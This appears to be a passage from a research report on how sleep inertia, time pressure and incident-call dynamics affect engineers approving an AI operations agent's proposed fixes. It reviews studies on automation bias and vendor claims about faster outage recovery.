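Bruck and Pisani (1999), in *The effects of sleep inertia on decision-making performance*, used a task that resembles incident response more than addition does. They woke 12 people twice in one night with a fire alarm, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep. Each time, the volunteers played ten three-minute rounds of a computer game in which they sent a truck and a helicopter to put out forest fires while the wind changed. They had practised for an hour beforehand.

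The score was the share of trees and houses saved, minus the share that would have survived if the player had done nothing. An earlier manuscript of the study, the Fire Code Reform Centre's *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (1997), gives the results for the first 15 minutes. The table shows them as a percentage of the same people's scores when fully awake.

| Minutes after waking | Woken from deep sleep | Woken from REM sleep |
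|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 51% | 65% |
| 3 to 6 | 75% | 83% |
| 6 to 9 | 68% | 97% |
| 9 to 12 | 74% | 75% |
| 12 to 15 | 96% | no loss |

The low scores in the first three minutes are the most reliable result. Later scores vary erratically, as one would expect with 12 people, and the two versions of the study differ on when the effect ends. The manuscript reports no significant loss after 12 minutes, but the published paper, which analysed the full half hour, concludes that performance could still be as much as 20% below normal at the end.

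The volunteers also stayed in bed, with a very dim light on and the alarm switched off. An engineer who has walked to a desk and turned on the lights may do better.

### A plan that has to change

The other decision-making study, by Horne and Moseley, tested part-time junior officers with 18 months of military training. Each officer had 15 minutes to plan, on paper, how to respond to a surprise sniper attack. Halfway through, the situation changed and the plan no longer worked. Ten officers did this at 3:06 AM, six minutes after waking from three hours of sleep. Ten others did it at 8:36 AM, more than an hour after waking from a full night's sleep.

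Eight of the ten officers woken at night failed the exercise, compared with three of the rested ones. Four of the woken officers couldn't cope at all when the situation changed, while every rested officer could.

Fischer and colleagues call this a worst case because the night group was newly awake, short of sleep and at the low point of the body clock. The design can't separate these causes, but a paged engineer often faces all three at once. The groups were also very small. If waking made no difference, a gap in failures at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time.

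People are also worse at arithmetic just after waking, even when they have slept well. Wertz and colleagues tested nine healthy people after a full night's sleep, according to ABC News' *Study: 'Sleep Inertia' Affects Decision Making* (2006). One minute after waking, the participants scored 65% of their best on a test of adding two-digit numbers. That was worse than their scores after 26 hours without sleep, according to the University of Washington's *Sleep "Fog"*. Between 21 and 61 minutes after waking, they reached 83% to 86% of their best.

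### Twelve minutes or several hours

Doctors in a working hospital seem to recover faster. At a 2019 conference, Raymond Matthews presented a study of 43 anaesthetists over 75 night shifts in a Swedish intensive care unit. They wore portable sleep monitors and took short tests of memory, mental arithmetic and attention after waking. They were back to normal in about 12 minutes, according to the medical news site the limbic.

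That average excludes the 5% of doctors who were too impaired to complete the tests, the 25% who were woken by a real call before the researchers could test them, and the 15% who never slept. For a team that relies on a single approver, the 5% who couldn't complete the tests are a bigger worry than the average.

Other studies point to recovery times both shorter and longer than 12 minutes. Jay and colleagues woke people at 4 AM and found no loss of reaction speed seven minutes later. Some had put on a firefighter's jacket and walked briskly to the test room, but those woken gently did just as well, so the hurry doesn't explain the result. Basner and colleagues found that interns doing American-style hospital on-call work, who had slept about 2.2 hours on average, reacted more slowly for an hour after waking.

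Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers decide that someone has recovered. Most count the effect as over when they can no longer find a statistically significant difference from normal. A study with a dozen volunteers can miss a fairly large loss, so small studies tend to report short recovery times.

In *Time course of sleep inertia dissipation in human performance and alertness* (1999), Jewett and colleagues fitted a curve to scores from the first four hours after waking, in which the share of the impairment left after *t* minutes is *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the time constant. For addition, the time constant was about 70 minutes, which leaves 75% of the initial impairment after 20 minutes. Achermann and colleagues found a time constant of 18 minutes for short-term memory, which leaves 33%. Full recovery in Jewett's study took two to four hours, although most of the later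 improvement may be too small to matter to an approver.

### Feeling awake

Engineers can't reliably tell when they are fit to decide. Fischer and colleagues found 30 studies that recorded both how sleepy people felt and how well they performed, and in 23 the two didn't match. In 11 of those, feelings of sleepiness were stronger or lasted longer than the loss of performance. In the other 12, the loss of performance was stronger or lasted longer, and in nine of these studies people reported no extra sleepiness. The firefighting scores in the Fire Code Reform Centre's manuscript didn't correlate with how sleepy or clear-headed the players felt.

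A quick response is no better as a sign of fitness. Wörle and colleagues let people fall asleep in a self-driving car simulator, woke them, and gave them 15 seconds to take the wheel, which they all did. But for the next three to five minutes they drifted within their lane by as much as 25 centimetres, compared with 5 centimetres for drivers over many countries' alcohol limit in the same simulator. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* suggests that the stress of waking from deeper sleep may make people take over sooner but more hastily. An engineer could likewise press Approve within seconds and still be unfit to judge the fix.

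### Reading a proposal half asleep

Just after waking, the kinds of thinking needed to approve a fix probably don't all suffer equally. The clearest pattern in the aviation review is that speed tends to suffer more than accuracy. Of 21 studies that compared the two, 12 found that speed suffered more, eight found no difference, and one found that accuracy suffered more. People who have just woken often get the right answer if they can take longer. The three minutes allowed earlier for reading and deciding may therefore be too short at night, and an engineer who sticks to that limit may make more mistakes.

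Horne and Moseley's results suggest where those mistakes would occur. The officers woken at night did as well as the others at recognising threats and starting a plan, which they had practised. They did worse at separating relevant from irrelevant information and at using the resources they had. By analogy, a newly woken engineer might recognise a familiar alarm and its usual rollback, but miss the one measurement in the agent's evidence that contradicts the diagnosis, or fail to notice that the fault has changed since the agent wrote its proposal. Working out whether three servers can carry the load of four requires the kind of arithmetic that Wertz's volunteers found hard.

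People who have just woken may be less impaired at recognising a familiar outage than at checking carefully. Palcuie relied on such recognition when he rejected Claude's call for more servers. In a study by Kolff and colleagues, people took less than five minutes after waking to recover their ability to recognise how words are related.

*Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (Frech, Häusser and colleagues, 2022), the experiment most relevant to whether sleepy people go along with an agent's suggestions, found no sign that they are more easily swayed. The researchers phoned 104 students and university staff, some between 2:30 and 4:00 AM and the rest between 2:30 and 4:00 PM, and had them fill in an online questionnaire at once. It asked them to estimate things such as the height of Kilimanjaro after seeing a suggested number, or to answer a seller's opening price. The suggested numbers pulled people's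 answers towards them, as usual, but no more strongly at night.

The people woken at night did say they had put in less effort. Less effort may matter more for approvals than it did for these questions, which gave people no evidence to inspect. The experiment doesn't show whether a sleepy engineer would bother to open the queries behind an agent's diagnosis.

### Two minutes or twenty

Hilditch and Vincent, in *Waking up to the call*, advise people to wait at least 20 minutes after waking before they make an important decision, and consider this delay the most effective protection. During an outage, people want an answer within two minutes, when the judgement of someone just woken is at its worst. But a 20-minute pause during a full outage would use up more than four months' downtime allowance for a service with a 99.99% target.

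The firefighting scores suggest that the first few minutes of waiting help the most. After deep sleep, players scored 51% of normal in the first three minutes and 75% in the next three. An engineer who has to get up and log in before approving anything gets past the worst period without a deliberate delay, but one with an Approve button on their phone could decide from bed. Waiting from the tenth minute to the twentieth helps less. Players were at about 75% by the tenth minute and somewhere between 80% and full recovery by the twentieth, depending on the version of the study. Whether that gain justifies ten more minutes of outage depends on how much harm a wrong fix could do.

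This is another reason to page the engineer when the alert fires, because the engineer can become more alert while the agent investigates. However, early paging also wakes people for alerts that the agent would have found to be false.

### Light, caffeine and a second reviewer

Emergency workers also face sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, and few have a good way to counter it. In *I Want to Be Safe and Not Still Half Asleep* (2022), a survey of 92 Australian firefighters, paramedics, police and rescue workers, about 67% were concerned about sleep inertia, and lack of time was a major barrier to addressing it. At the time, no controlled experiment had shown that a remedy used after waking could work within ten minutes.

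Bright light is the easiest remedy for grogginess to try. Hilditch and colleagues woke people from deep sleep and found that they had fewer lapses of attention under blue-enriched light than under dim red light, though their reactions were no faster. In *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance*, similar light did little for people waking in the morning. Ordinary room light, a shower and breakfast made no measurable difference in Jewett's study. Blue light can also shift the body clock, which is a drawback for someone who hopes to go back to sleep soon.

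Caffeine works, but coffee drunk after waking needs about 20 minutes to act, according to Hilditch and Vincent. Caffeine gum is faster. After 12 minutes, soldiers who chewed it on waking at 1 AM reacted faster than a placebo group. Either could help in a long incident, but both are too slow for a decision at ten minutes. The body takes five or six hours to clear half of a dose, so caffeine at 4 AM can disrupt any remaining sleep.

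The newest evidence is on exercise. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026) divided 42 people into three groups, one of which did five minutes of deep breathing, stretches and squats on waking. After a sleepless night and a three-hour sleep, this group reacted 49 milliseconds faster than the control group immediately after exercising. Everyone knew which group they were in, and the trial tested reactions and attention, not decisions. In an earlier experiment, a 30-second sprint on an exercise bike made people feel less sleepy without improving their performance, which could make an approver overconfident.

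A second reviewer is more promising if that person is fully awake. Hilditch and Vincent recommend checking work with a rested colleague, who might be in an office where it is daytime. A secondary engineer paged at 3:50 AM would also be groggy and might miss the same contradiction in the evidence.

A team without a rested colleague can still follow the 20-minute advice if the agent can first apply a holding action, such as moving traffic to a healthy region.

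## What urgency does to the review of a proposed fix

If no holding action is available, the team has to decide on a fix while customers wait. Urgency can then weaken the review even when the reviewer is wide awake, because people in a hurry read less of the evidence and accept risks they would refuse on a quiet afternoon. (People who see the same prompt many times a day also start approving it without reading, but that is a separate cause and needs no outage.)

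### The clock, the audience and the commander

Responders to a large outage face several deadlines at once. In its guide, PagerDuty tells incident commanders to set a time limit in minutes for every task. In the sample scripts, one engineer has three minutes to investigate slow web servers, another has two minutes to answer, and the company will post its next update in ten minutes if the service is still down. These deadlines keep tasks from dragging on, and PagerDuty also tells commanders to allow more time when people need it. But an engineer who wants longer to check a fix has to ask in front of everyone on the call.

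That audience can include other teams, support staff and executives. In an interview reported by Stevens, NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, said engineers on such calls are "trying to prove their innocence" instead of looking for the cause. He sells an alternative to these calls, so he has an incentive to criticize them. Still, an engineer whose service is suspected of causing the outage may find it hard to argue against a fix, because asking for time can look like stalling.

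PagerDuty does protect responders from one kind of pressure. If an executive urges everyone to resolve the incident within ten minutes, the commander should tell the executive to save such comments until the end.

The commander can add pressure too. PagerDuty doesn't require commanders to have deep technical knowledge, so they depend on the experts to tell them when a fix is dangerous. One of the guide's examples could discourage experts from doing so. The commander asks whether an action will disable the service for everyone, and the expert begins to explain that it will for some people. The commander cuts in and demands a yes or a no. After the expert tries twice more to explain, the commander removes them from the call and has someone page a replacement.

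PagerDuty wrote this example to show how to handle someone who won't answer a question, but the expert in it never gets to finish a sentence, and "for some people" is useful information. The correct answer about a fix is often conditional. For example, a restart may be safe unless the service is holding half-finished orders. An expert who has seen a colleague removed may leave out the condition and say "yes, it's safe".

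Many companies probably work in a similar way, since Google's *Incident Response* presents two frameworks to learn from, PagerDuty's and Google's own. Smaller incidents have no commander or call. An engineer reviewing an agent's proposal alone at night mainly feels time pressure.

### Asking for strong objections

PagerDuty has good reasons for telling commanders to ask for strong objections to a plan and to treat silence as consent. If the commander asked whether everyone agreed, people would talk over each other and the quieter ones would say nothing. Asking only for objections makes the most useful answers easy to hear. PagerDuty adds in a blog post that a large group rarely reaches full agreement. The company also wants to keep people from saying afterwards that they knew the plan would fail.

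The wording works less well for a reviewer with doubts. "Strong" describes how a person feels about the plan, but the decision should depend on how likely and how bad the harm would be. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that switching to the backup database will lose the last hour of orders. The reviewer may not object strongly, because the switch will probably work, but a 10% chance of losing those orders could be worse than another five minutes of downtime. A colleague may object strongly to a restart because they are almost certain it will achieve nothing, even though it might waste only two minutes.

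Silence is also hard to interpret. Someone who says nothing may agree, may still be reading the logs, or may assume that somebody else has checked. To avoid this last problem, PagerDuty forbids commanders to begin a request with "Can someone", because of the *bystander effect*, in which each member of a group leaves the work to the others. Every task should go to a named person. Asking everyone on the call for objections has the same weakness, and a commander could fix it by first giving one engineer two minutes to look for a reason not to go ahead.

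As further safeguards, the guide tells commanders to ask how risky each action is, change the plan if new information arrives, and hand over command when they are tired. But anyone who stays silent during the poll becomes part of what PagerDuty calls an "implicit consensus", so an engineer whose doubt becomes clearer a minute later has to oppose a plan they seem to have accepted.

### When an agent runs the call

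Stevens says one customer of NeuBird, which launched its AI incident commander in December 2026, had been using a 900-person chat channel just to sort incidents. If an agent consulted two or three people instead, each of them would have far fewer people watching.

It is less clear who would set the pace. A human commander can hear someone hesitate and decide to wait. An agent's pace depends largely on settings the vendor or customer chose beforehand, such as how long it waits for an answer, how often it repeats the question, and what it does if nobody replies. Ramakrishnan says customers keep their own approvals and gates, but Stevens doesn't report whether the agent sets deadlines for them. A team could easily configure a reminder every 30 seconds, which would press reviewers for an answer more often than any human commander would.

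The agent may also combine jobs that PagerDuty divides between the commander and the experts. If one agent investigates, proposes the fix and runs the call, the engineer it brings in may be the only one who can object, and will have learned most of what they know about the outage from the agent. The engineer should at least be able to stop the timer and hand command to a person.

An agent could also improve on the human version by asking each expert privately for their concerns and showing nobody the answers until everyone had replied. Without an audience, a junior engineer would find it easier to disagree with a senior one.

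### The quickest of three repairs

Samaddar's staged database outage shows how urgency can affect an approval even when the approver has all the information. The agent proposed three ways to fix the setting that had cut the web application off from its database.

| Repair | Speed | Security | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on public access and admit all Azure services | Fast | Moderate | Quick restoration, non-production |
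| Admit only the web application's own addresses | Slower | Stricter | Production |
| Connect the application and database privately | Slowest | Best | Long term |

Samaddar approved the first of the three repairs "for rapid restoration". It let the application reach its database again, but it also admitted traffic from any other Azure service, including those belonging to other customers. Those services would still need a valid login to read any data. Samaddar warns readers to use one of the other two repairs in production.

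The choice was reasonable in a demonstration with no real customers, and the non-production label was partly accurate. But an approver in a real outage would face the same temptation, because the benefit of the slower repair isn't visible while the service is down. After the fix, the agent confirmed that all 65 database calls had succeeded and errors had fallen to zero. The stricter repair would have produced the same result, and the agent didn't check who else could now reach the database.

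The agent then saved notes for future incidents. In them, it listed this repair among the things that went well and wrote that public access with a suitable firewall rule restores the connection quickly. An agent that relies on those notes in a later outage may well recommend the same repair.

A clearer explanation wouldn't have changed this decision, since the table already labelled the risk. It would help more if the agent didn't offer non-production repairs for production services, or if it treated the fast repair as temporary, opening access for an hour and applying the stricter rule once the service was restored.

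In the second test, Samaddar took only a minute to approve stopping two programs. The agent had identified them as runaway because each had used more than 60 seconds of processor time. That figure is the total since the program started, so a legitimate script that had been running for weeks could exceed it too. Samaddar had started the programs to cause the fault, so the approval was correct. An engineer who didn't know that would have had to ask how long they had been running, and could easily have missed that question in one minute.

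### Puzzles against a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested how often hurried reviewers accept bad advice. They used logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens, given each alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

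In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online solved puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw no timers, while others saw one timer for the whole session and another that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red at zero, but people could keep working. In the table, "bad advice" includes both wrong and second-best medicines, and a second-best answer scores half a point.

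| Arrangement | Followed bad advice | Time per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first, no timers | 41% | 76 seconds | 77% |
| Advice shown first, timers | 59% | 41 seconds | 74% |
| Own answer first, no timers | 36% | 79 seconds | 79% |
| Own answer first, timers | 44% | 55 seconds | 76% |
| No advice, no timers | – | 86 seconds | 66% |
| No advice, timers | – | 44 seconds | 51% |

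When people saw the advice first, they caught 59% of the bad advice without timers and 41% with them. If an agent made 20 bad proposals, reviewers like these would stop about 12 without timers and 8 with them. Some of the bad advice, like the fast database repair, would have worked but wasn't the best choice. People could easily confirm that a second-best medicine was acceptable and not look for a better one.

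Average scores hardly fell among people with AI advice, however, because the AI was usually right and following it quickly usually worked. People without advice lost 15 points under the timers. The AI therefore helped hurried people more than unhurried ones, but hurried people also missed its mistakes more often. A team that measured only how often incidents ended well could overlook this increase in missed mistakes.

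An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues gave a weaker result. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the advice first followed bad advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One likely reason for the small difference is that people who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers were removed. If engineers do the same, someone who has just approved three urgent fixes may skim the fourth even if it isn't urgent.

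### Pathologists under a countdown

The puzzle solvers were not experts, but *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 people who work in pathology. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

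The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a common DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, someone who had been right without advice became wrong after seeing incorrect advice. Half of these cases came from the images with a countdown, so hurrying didn't make such reversals more frequent. It did seem to make the errors larger, with an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

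With only 19 cases in each condition, neither comparison is precise. The 7% is also a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it can't show how often people caught the AI's mistakes. The AI may not have caused every reversal, because a person who judges the same image twice will sometimes give estimates on different sides of 25%, and nobody repeated the task without advice.

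The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. Under a countdown, their average error was 15.3 points when they worked alone and 12.2 with the AI's advice. They relied on the advice more when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), they averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that the AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and more under the countdown than without it. People with more years of experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident working alone, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. An approver's confidence in a proposed fix could therefore come partly from having read the proposal.

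### Cadets and trauma doctors

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) used much shorter deadlines in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. Their 36 military cadets and officers played drone operators who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with an AI's recommendation. The researchers expected people in a hurry to rely too much on the AI, but report no effect of the deadline on how often participants attacked.

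People felt slightly less responsible under the shorter deadline. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with four seconds. An AI's recommendation had a larger effect, lowering the average from 75.2 to 69.1. The analysis covers how often people attacked, not how often they followed wrong advice, so it is weak evidence that deadlines don't affect how often people catch wrong advice.

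Two earlier experiments that Salatino and colleagues describe bear more directly on catching errors. Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, a task close to approving or rejecting a fix. Participants noticed fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. According to Salatino and colleagues, the shorter limit hurt performance with or without an automated aid, and people agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. Both could be true because people can follow an aid less often overall and still accept many of its mistakes.

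Doctors who treat emergencies seem better at resisting wrong advice. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 emergency and surgical staff a limited time to decide whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A simulated AI summarised the case and, in some versions, added a recommendation that was wrong a quarter of the time. About 55% of decisions were correct without AI support, compared with between 64% and 68% with the summary and recommendation.

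Most participants had chosen an answer before the recommendation appeared. In 31 cases they had the right answer when wrong advice arrived, and they kept it in 29. In 12 other cases they answered only after seeing the wrong advice, and six of those answers were wrong. This suggests that forming an opinion first offers some protection against wrong advice. However, people may have waited longer on harder cases, and the error rate in those 12 cases was not much higher than participants' error rate without AI. Everyone was short of time, so the experiment can't show the effect of hurrying.

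Some of the doctors worried that if they ignored the AI, colleagues might trust them less or they might face legal trouble. One junior surgeon said they might be afraid to go against it. An approver on a recorded incident call could have similar worries.

### Pilots who consented to the wrong plan

Aviation researchers have studied an arrangement much like review mode, called *management by consent*, in which an automated system proposes an action and carries it out only if the pilot agrees. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while receiving instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have noticed before consenting, but the pilots often missed it, especially under time pressure.

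*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. A *goal conflict* is an instruction that makes no sense, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. An *implementation conflict* occurs when the automation carries out a sensible instruction in a way the pilot doesn't expect. Pilots were worse at noticing implementation conflicts, and they missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

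*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of automation taking an extra action that the user didn't request. When a pilot changes the landing runway in the flight computer, some computers also delete the altitude limits entered for the descent. This is sensible if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but wrong if it is only moving to a parallel runway. Pilots often don't check for the deletion because they didn't ask for it.

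A rollback that also removes recent security patches poses the same sort of problem. An engineer asked to approve it will probably check whether the old version works, since that is the purpose of the fix. To catch the lost patches, they would have to look for something nobody had mentioned. An approval request should therefore list everything the action will change, with any side effects near the top. Layout matters too. In one simulator study Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

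Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots who highly trusted air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts. An engineer who trusts the incident commander could likewise assume that somebody has already checked the plan. Pilots with low trust in the automation also detected conflicts poorly, so telling reviewers to distrust the agent may not help them find its errors.

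### Sticking to whatever came first

Time pressure doesn't always make people follow an AI more. Cao and colleagues had people answer questions about shapes and quantities, then showed them an AI's recommendation and let them change their answers. Mastrianni and colleagues report that those participants were more likely to accept the recommendation when they had longer to decide. Rastogi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They started by showing people an AI's prediction of a student's performance, and those with more time moved further from wrong predictions.

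Both results can be explained by whether people saw the AI's answer before or after forming their own. Changing one's mind takes time, so people in a hurry tend to stay with the first answer they have. That answer was their own in Cao's experiment and the AI's in Rastogi's. Swaroop and colleagues found that timers had a larger effect when the advice came first, which fits this explanation, though even people who answered first followed slightly more bad advice under the timers.

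During an incident, an engineer may see the agent's proposal before or after forming their own theory. An engineer who opens a laptop at night and reads the agent's diagnosis first is in the position of Rastogi's participants, and hurrying makes them more likely to approve a wrong fix. An engineer who has been investigating for 20 minutes when the proposal arrives is more like Cao's participants, and may cling to their own theory and reject a fix that would have ended the outage.

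High stakes can also affect people differently from time pressure. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Some received a fixed payment, and others lost part of a bonus for each wrong answer. The first version of the paper, based on 85 participants, reported that they used the advice more appropriately when they had more to lose.

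In the revised version, with 302 people, the threat of losing money made participants spend 40% longer on their first judgement but hardly changed their results. Adding a 30-second limit made them clearly worse both at accepting good advice and at resisting bad advice. They took about 30 seconds without the limit but only 20 with it, leaving ten seconds unused. One participant said they "ended up relying on the AI's decision" in the timed reviews.

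*Raising the Stakes* (2025), a different study with a similar title, also found that people took longer over AI-supported diagnoses when the stakes were higher. High stakes can therefore make people more careful if they have time. A serious outage raises the stakes but also shortens the time, and no experiment here shows which would affect an engineer's review more.

Haduong and Smith's participants were close to guessing even without a time limit, so they had little knowledge to help them resist the AI. Still, they left ten seconds unused when timed, so a countdown on an approval screen could make engineers decide faster than the outage requires. A note telling engineers they have two minutes to read might slow them down.

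### What carries over to incident approvals

Engineers in a hurry will probably let more of an agent's errors through if they read its proposal before forming their own opinion. Puzzle solvers, people assigning unmanned vehicles, and professional pilots all caught fewer errors when short of time. The pilots' task was the closest to approving an agent's action. Pathologists were a partial exception, since hurrying made their errors larger but no more frequent.

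The numbers from these experiments don't apply to approvals during outages. Most of the experiments gave people seconds, while an approver usually has minutes. The puzzles also put every clue on the screen, whereas an engineer can open another graph, remember a similar outage or ask the agent for a safer action, all of which should help. But none of the experiments combined time pressure with sleep inertia, and a paged engineer may have to cope with both.

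Delay also mattered less in the experiments, where someone who took too long over a puzzle lost at most a chance of a small bonus. During an outage, a slow approval keeps customers offline. A faster decision may be worth some loss of accuracy when the fix is restarting one server, but that loss is much harder to justify when the change exposes a database.

Engineers can use the order effect with little delay. If the page goes out with the alert, an engineer who gets online before the agent finishes can look at the main graphs and write down a likely cause before opening the proposal. In the timed puzzles, answering first took 14 seconds longer and reduced the share of bad advice that people followed from 59% to 44%. Given what Cao and colleagues found, the engineer then has to be willing to drop that guess.

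The effect of an audience or a commander is much less certain, because none of these experiments put a reviewer on a call with colleagues waiting. The idea that asking for strong objections silences doubtful reviewers is an inference from the wording, and the finding about pilots' trust in air traffic control supports it only loosely. Teams could test it in practice sessions like PagerDuty's Failure Friday, where trainee commanders already take part. In some sessions, the commander could propose a plan with a hidden flaw and ask for strong objections. In others, the commander could propose a similarly flawed plan and give one named engineer two minutes to find a reason against it. The team could then compare how often anyone caught the flaw.

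## Whether the reported gains in recovery time are real

Experiments with puzzles and flight simulators can test how people review advice, but they don't measure how long real outages last. Some companies that sell or run operations agents report that recovery times in real incidents have fallen by half or more. Most of these gains come from faster diagnosis. When companies say who made the repair, it was usually a person, so the figures can't show how much sooner service would have returned if an agent had acted without approval.

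### What each figure measured

When Microsoft released Azure SRE Agent to all customers in 2026, it reported that its own services run more than 1,300 of these agents. It said the agents have mitigated over 35,000 incidents and save over 20,000 engineering hours a month, or about 15 hours per agent. Microsoft doesn't give recovery times from before or after it adopted the agents, or say how many of them ran in review mode.

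It also doesn't define "mitigated", so the count could include faults that cleared by themselves while an agent was investigating. The hours saved measure work, not outage time. If an agent saves three engineers 20 minutes each, that counts as an hour saved even if the outage is no shorter.

Traversal, which sells an agent that investigates outages, claims "around a 40% reduction in MTTR" across its enterprise clients. Traversal's *AI SRE* doesn't give the number of clients, their average before using the agent, or when the measured time starts and stops. It does state that the agent recommends a fix and that people decide and act.

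PagerDuty reports that one customer, ResultsCX, cut its resolution time from 40 minutes to 2 with automated diagnostics. PagerDuty also says AI can shorten outages by running repairs without a person, but it doesn't attribute ResultsCX's improvement to such repairs. The result is weak evidence in any case, because it comes from a single customer and appears in a vendor's marketing.

The largest reductions come from an older experiment. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that used language models to turn Microsoft's troubleshooting guides into a series of steps. The software carried out the steps it had functions for and left the rest to an engineer. Twenty on-call engineers, some of them new, worked on five incidents. For each incident, half of them worked with Nissist and half without it.

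Nissist cut the time to mitigate by 98.93% for simple incidents and 94.85% for hard ones. At those rates, an hour of manual work would take 39 seconds for a simple incident and about three minutes for a hard one. The system finished without human help in 77.19% of simple cases and 52.63% of hard ones.

Five incidents are too few to represent a company's outages. The engineers working by hand also had to search badly organised guides, while Nissist had processed the guides beforehand. A success rate of 77.19% requires at least 57 attempts, but the design allows only about 50 with Nissist across all five incidents, so it isn't clear what the researchers counted. Nissist made some changes by itself, but the study compared it with manual work, not with the same software waiting for approval.

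| Source | Reported gain | Compared with | Incidents | Who made the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20,000 hours of work saved a month | Not given | 35,000 "mitigated" | Not given |
| Traversal | About 40% lower MTTR | Not given | Not given | People |
| PagerDuty | 40 minutes to 2 | The customer's earlier time | Not given | Not given |
| An and colleagues | 95% to 99% less time | The same incidents by hand | 5 | Software, with people's help |
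| Ghosh and colleagues | About 52% less time | Incidents without the agent | Several thousand in all | People |

### Meta's comparison

The best company evidence is in the last row of the table. Ghosh and colleagues compared groups of incidents from before and after teams at Meta adapted the Diviner agent to their services. They found that those handled with the agent took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%). In a separate analysis of several thousand incidents, the median time with Diviner was about a third of the median without it.

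The interval accounts for chance but not for other differences between the groups. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the incidents, staffing and monitoring may have differed. The kind of incident matters a great deal, because median mitigation times at Meta vary more than tenfold by cause.

Teams adapt Diviner by having a service's own experts write down how to diagnose its faults. Teams that used Diviner without adapting it saw a reduction of only about 0% to 10%, so some of the 52% might come from the experts' work and not from the agent. Before testing Nissist, An and colleagues looked at about 1,000 serious incidents at Microsoft and found that those with a troubleshooting guide took 60% less time on average. That comparison is also flawed, because teams tend to write guides for faults they already understand.

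Meta also ran a controlled test of diagnosis alone, giving Claude past incidents with and without Diviner's tools and procedures. With Diviner, Claude scored 11 percentage points higher at finding the exact cause and took 52% less time. That 52% refers to the agent's running time, not the length of an outage, so its match with the other 52% is a coincidence. The test is good evidence that Diviner speeds up diagnosis.

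Some of the gain at Meta may also come from the agent starting earlier. The company recently gave Diviner its own alerts, which fire before a problem is serious enough to open an incident for engineers. In matched incidents, this made the agent's results available about half an hour sooner. If recovery time is measured from when the incident opens, it now leaves out much of the agent's work.

People at Meta choose and carry out every fix. A supporter of approval can therefore point out that recovery times fell by half without people giving up control over fixes. An opponent can reply that waiting for a person now takes up a larger share of the remaining recovery time. Ghosh and colleagues don't report that wait separately, so nobody can tell from their data how much time removing it would save.

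### Only two of 22 systems could make changes

Diviner is typical in leaving the repair to people. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 operations systems that use language models, classifying each by what it did in its evaluation rather than what its designers hoped it would do. Fourteen only gave advice, and six chose their own queries to investigate but changed nothing. The other two, Nissist and STRATUS, could make changes within fixed limits without new permission.

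The scale also has a level for systems that carry out an action after a person approves it, which is how review mode works. The audit found evaluations of advice and a little evidence on autonomous repair, but none of the 22 systems had been evaluated at the approval level. Companies sell agents with review mode, and many companies use it, but the audit excluded claims made only in marketing.

Zhao and colleagues also grade the evidence for each system. Each grade applies only to the part that researchers tested, so a diagnosis tested only on old data doesn't get a higher grade just because the system's data collector runs in production.

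| Grade | What researchers did | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Proposed a design | The idea is feasible |
| E1 | Tested on a benchmark, often with staged faults | How systems compare on those faults |
| E2 | Replayed past production incidents | Performance on realistic cases, with hindsight |
| E3 | Deployed it or ran a user study | People use it |
| E4 | Compared outcomes in production, including harm | Whether recovery improved |

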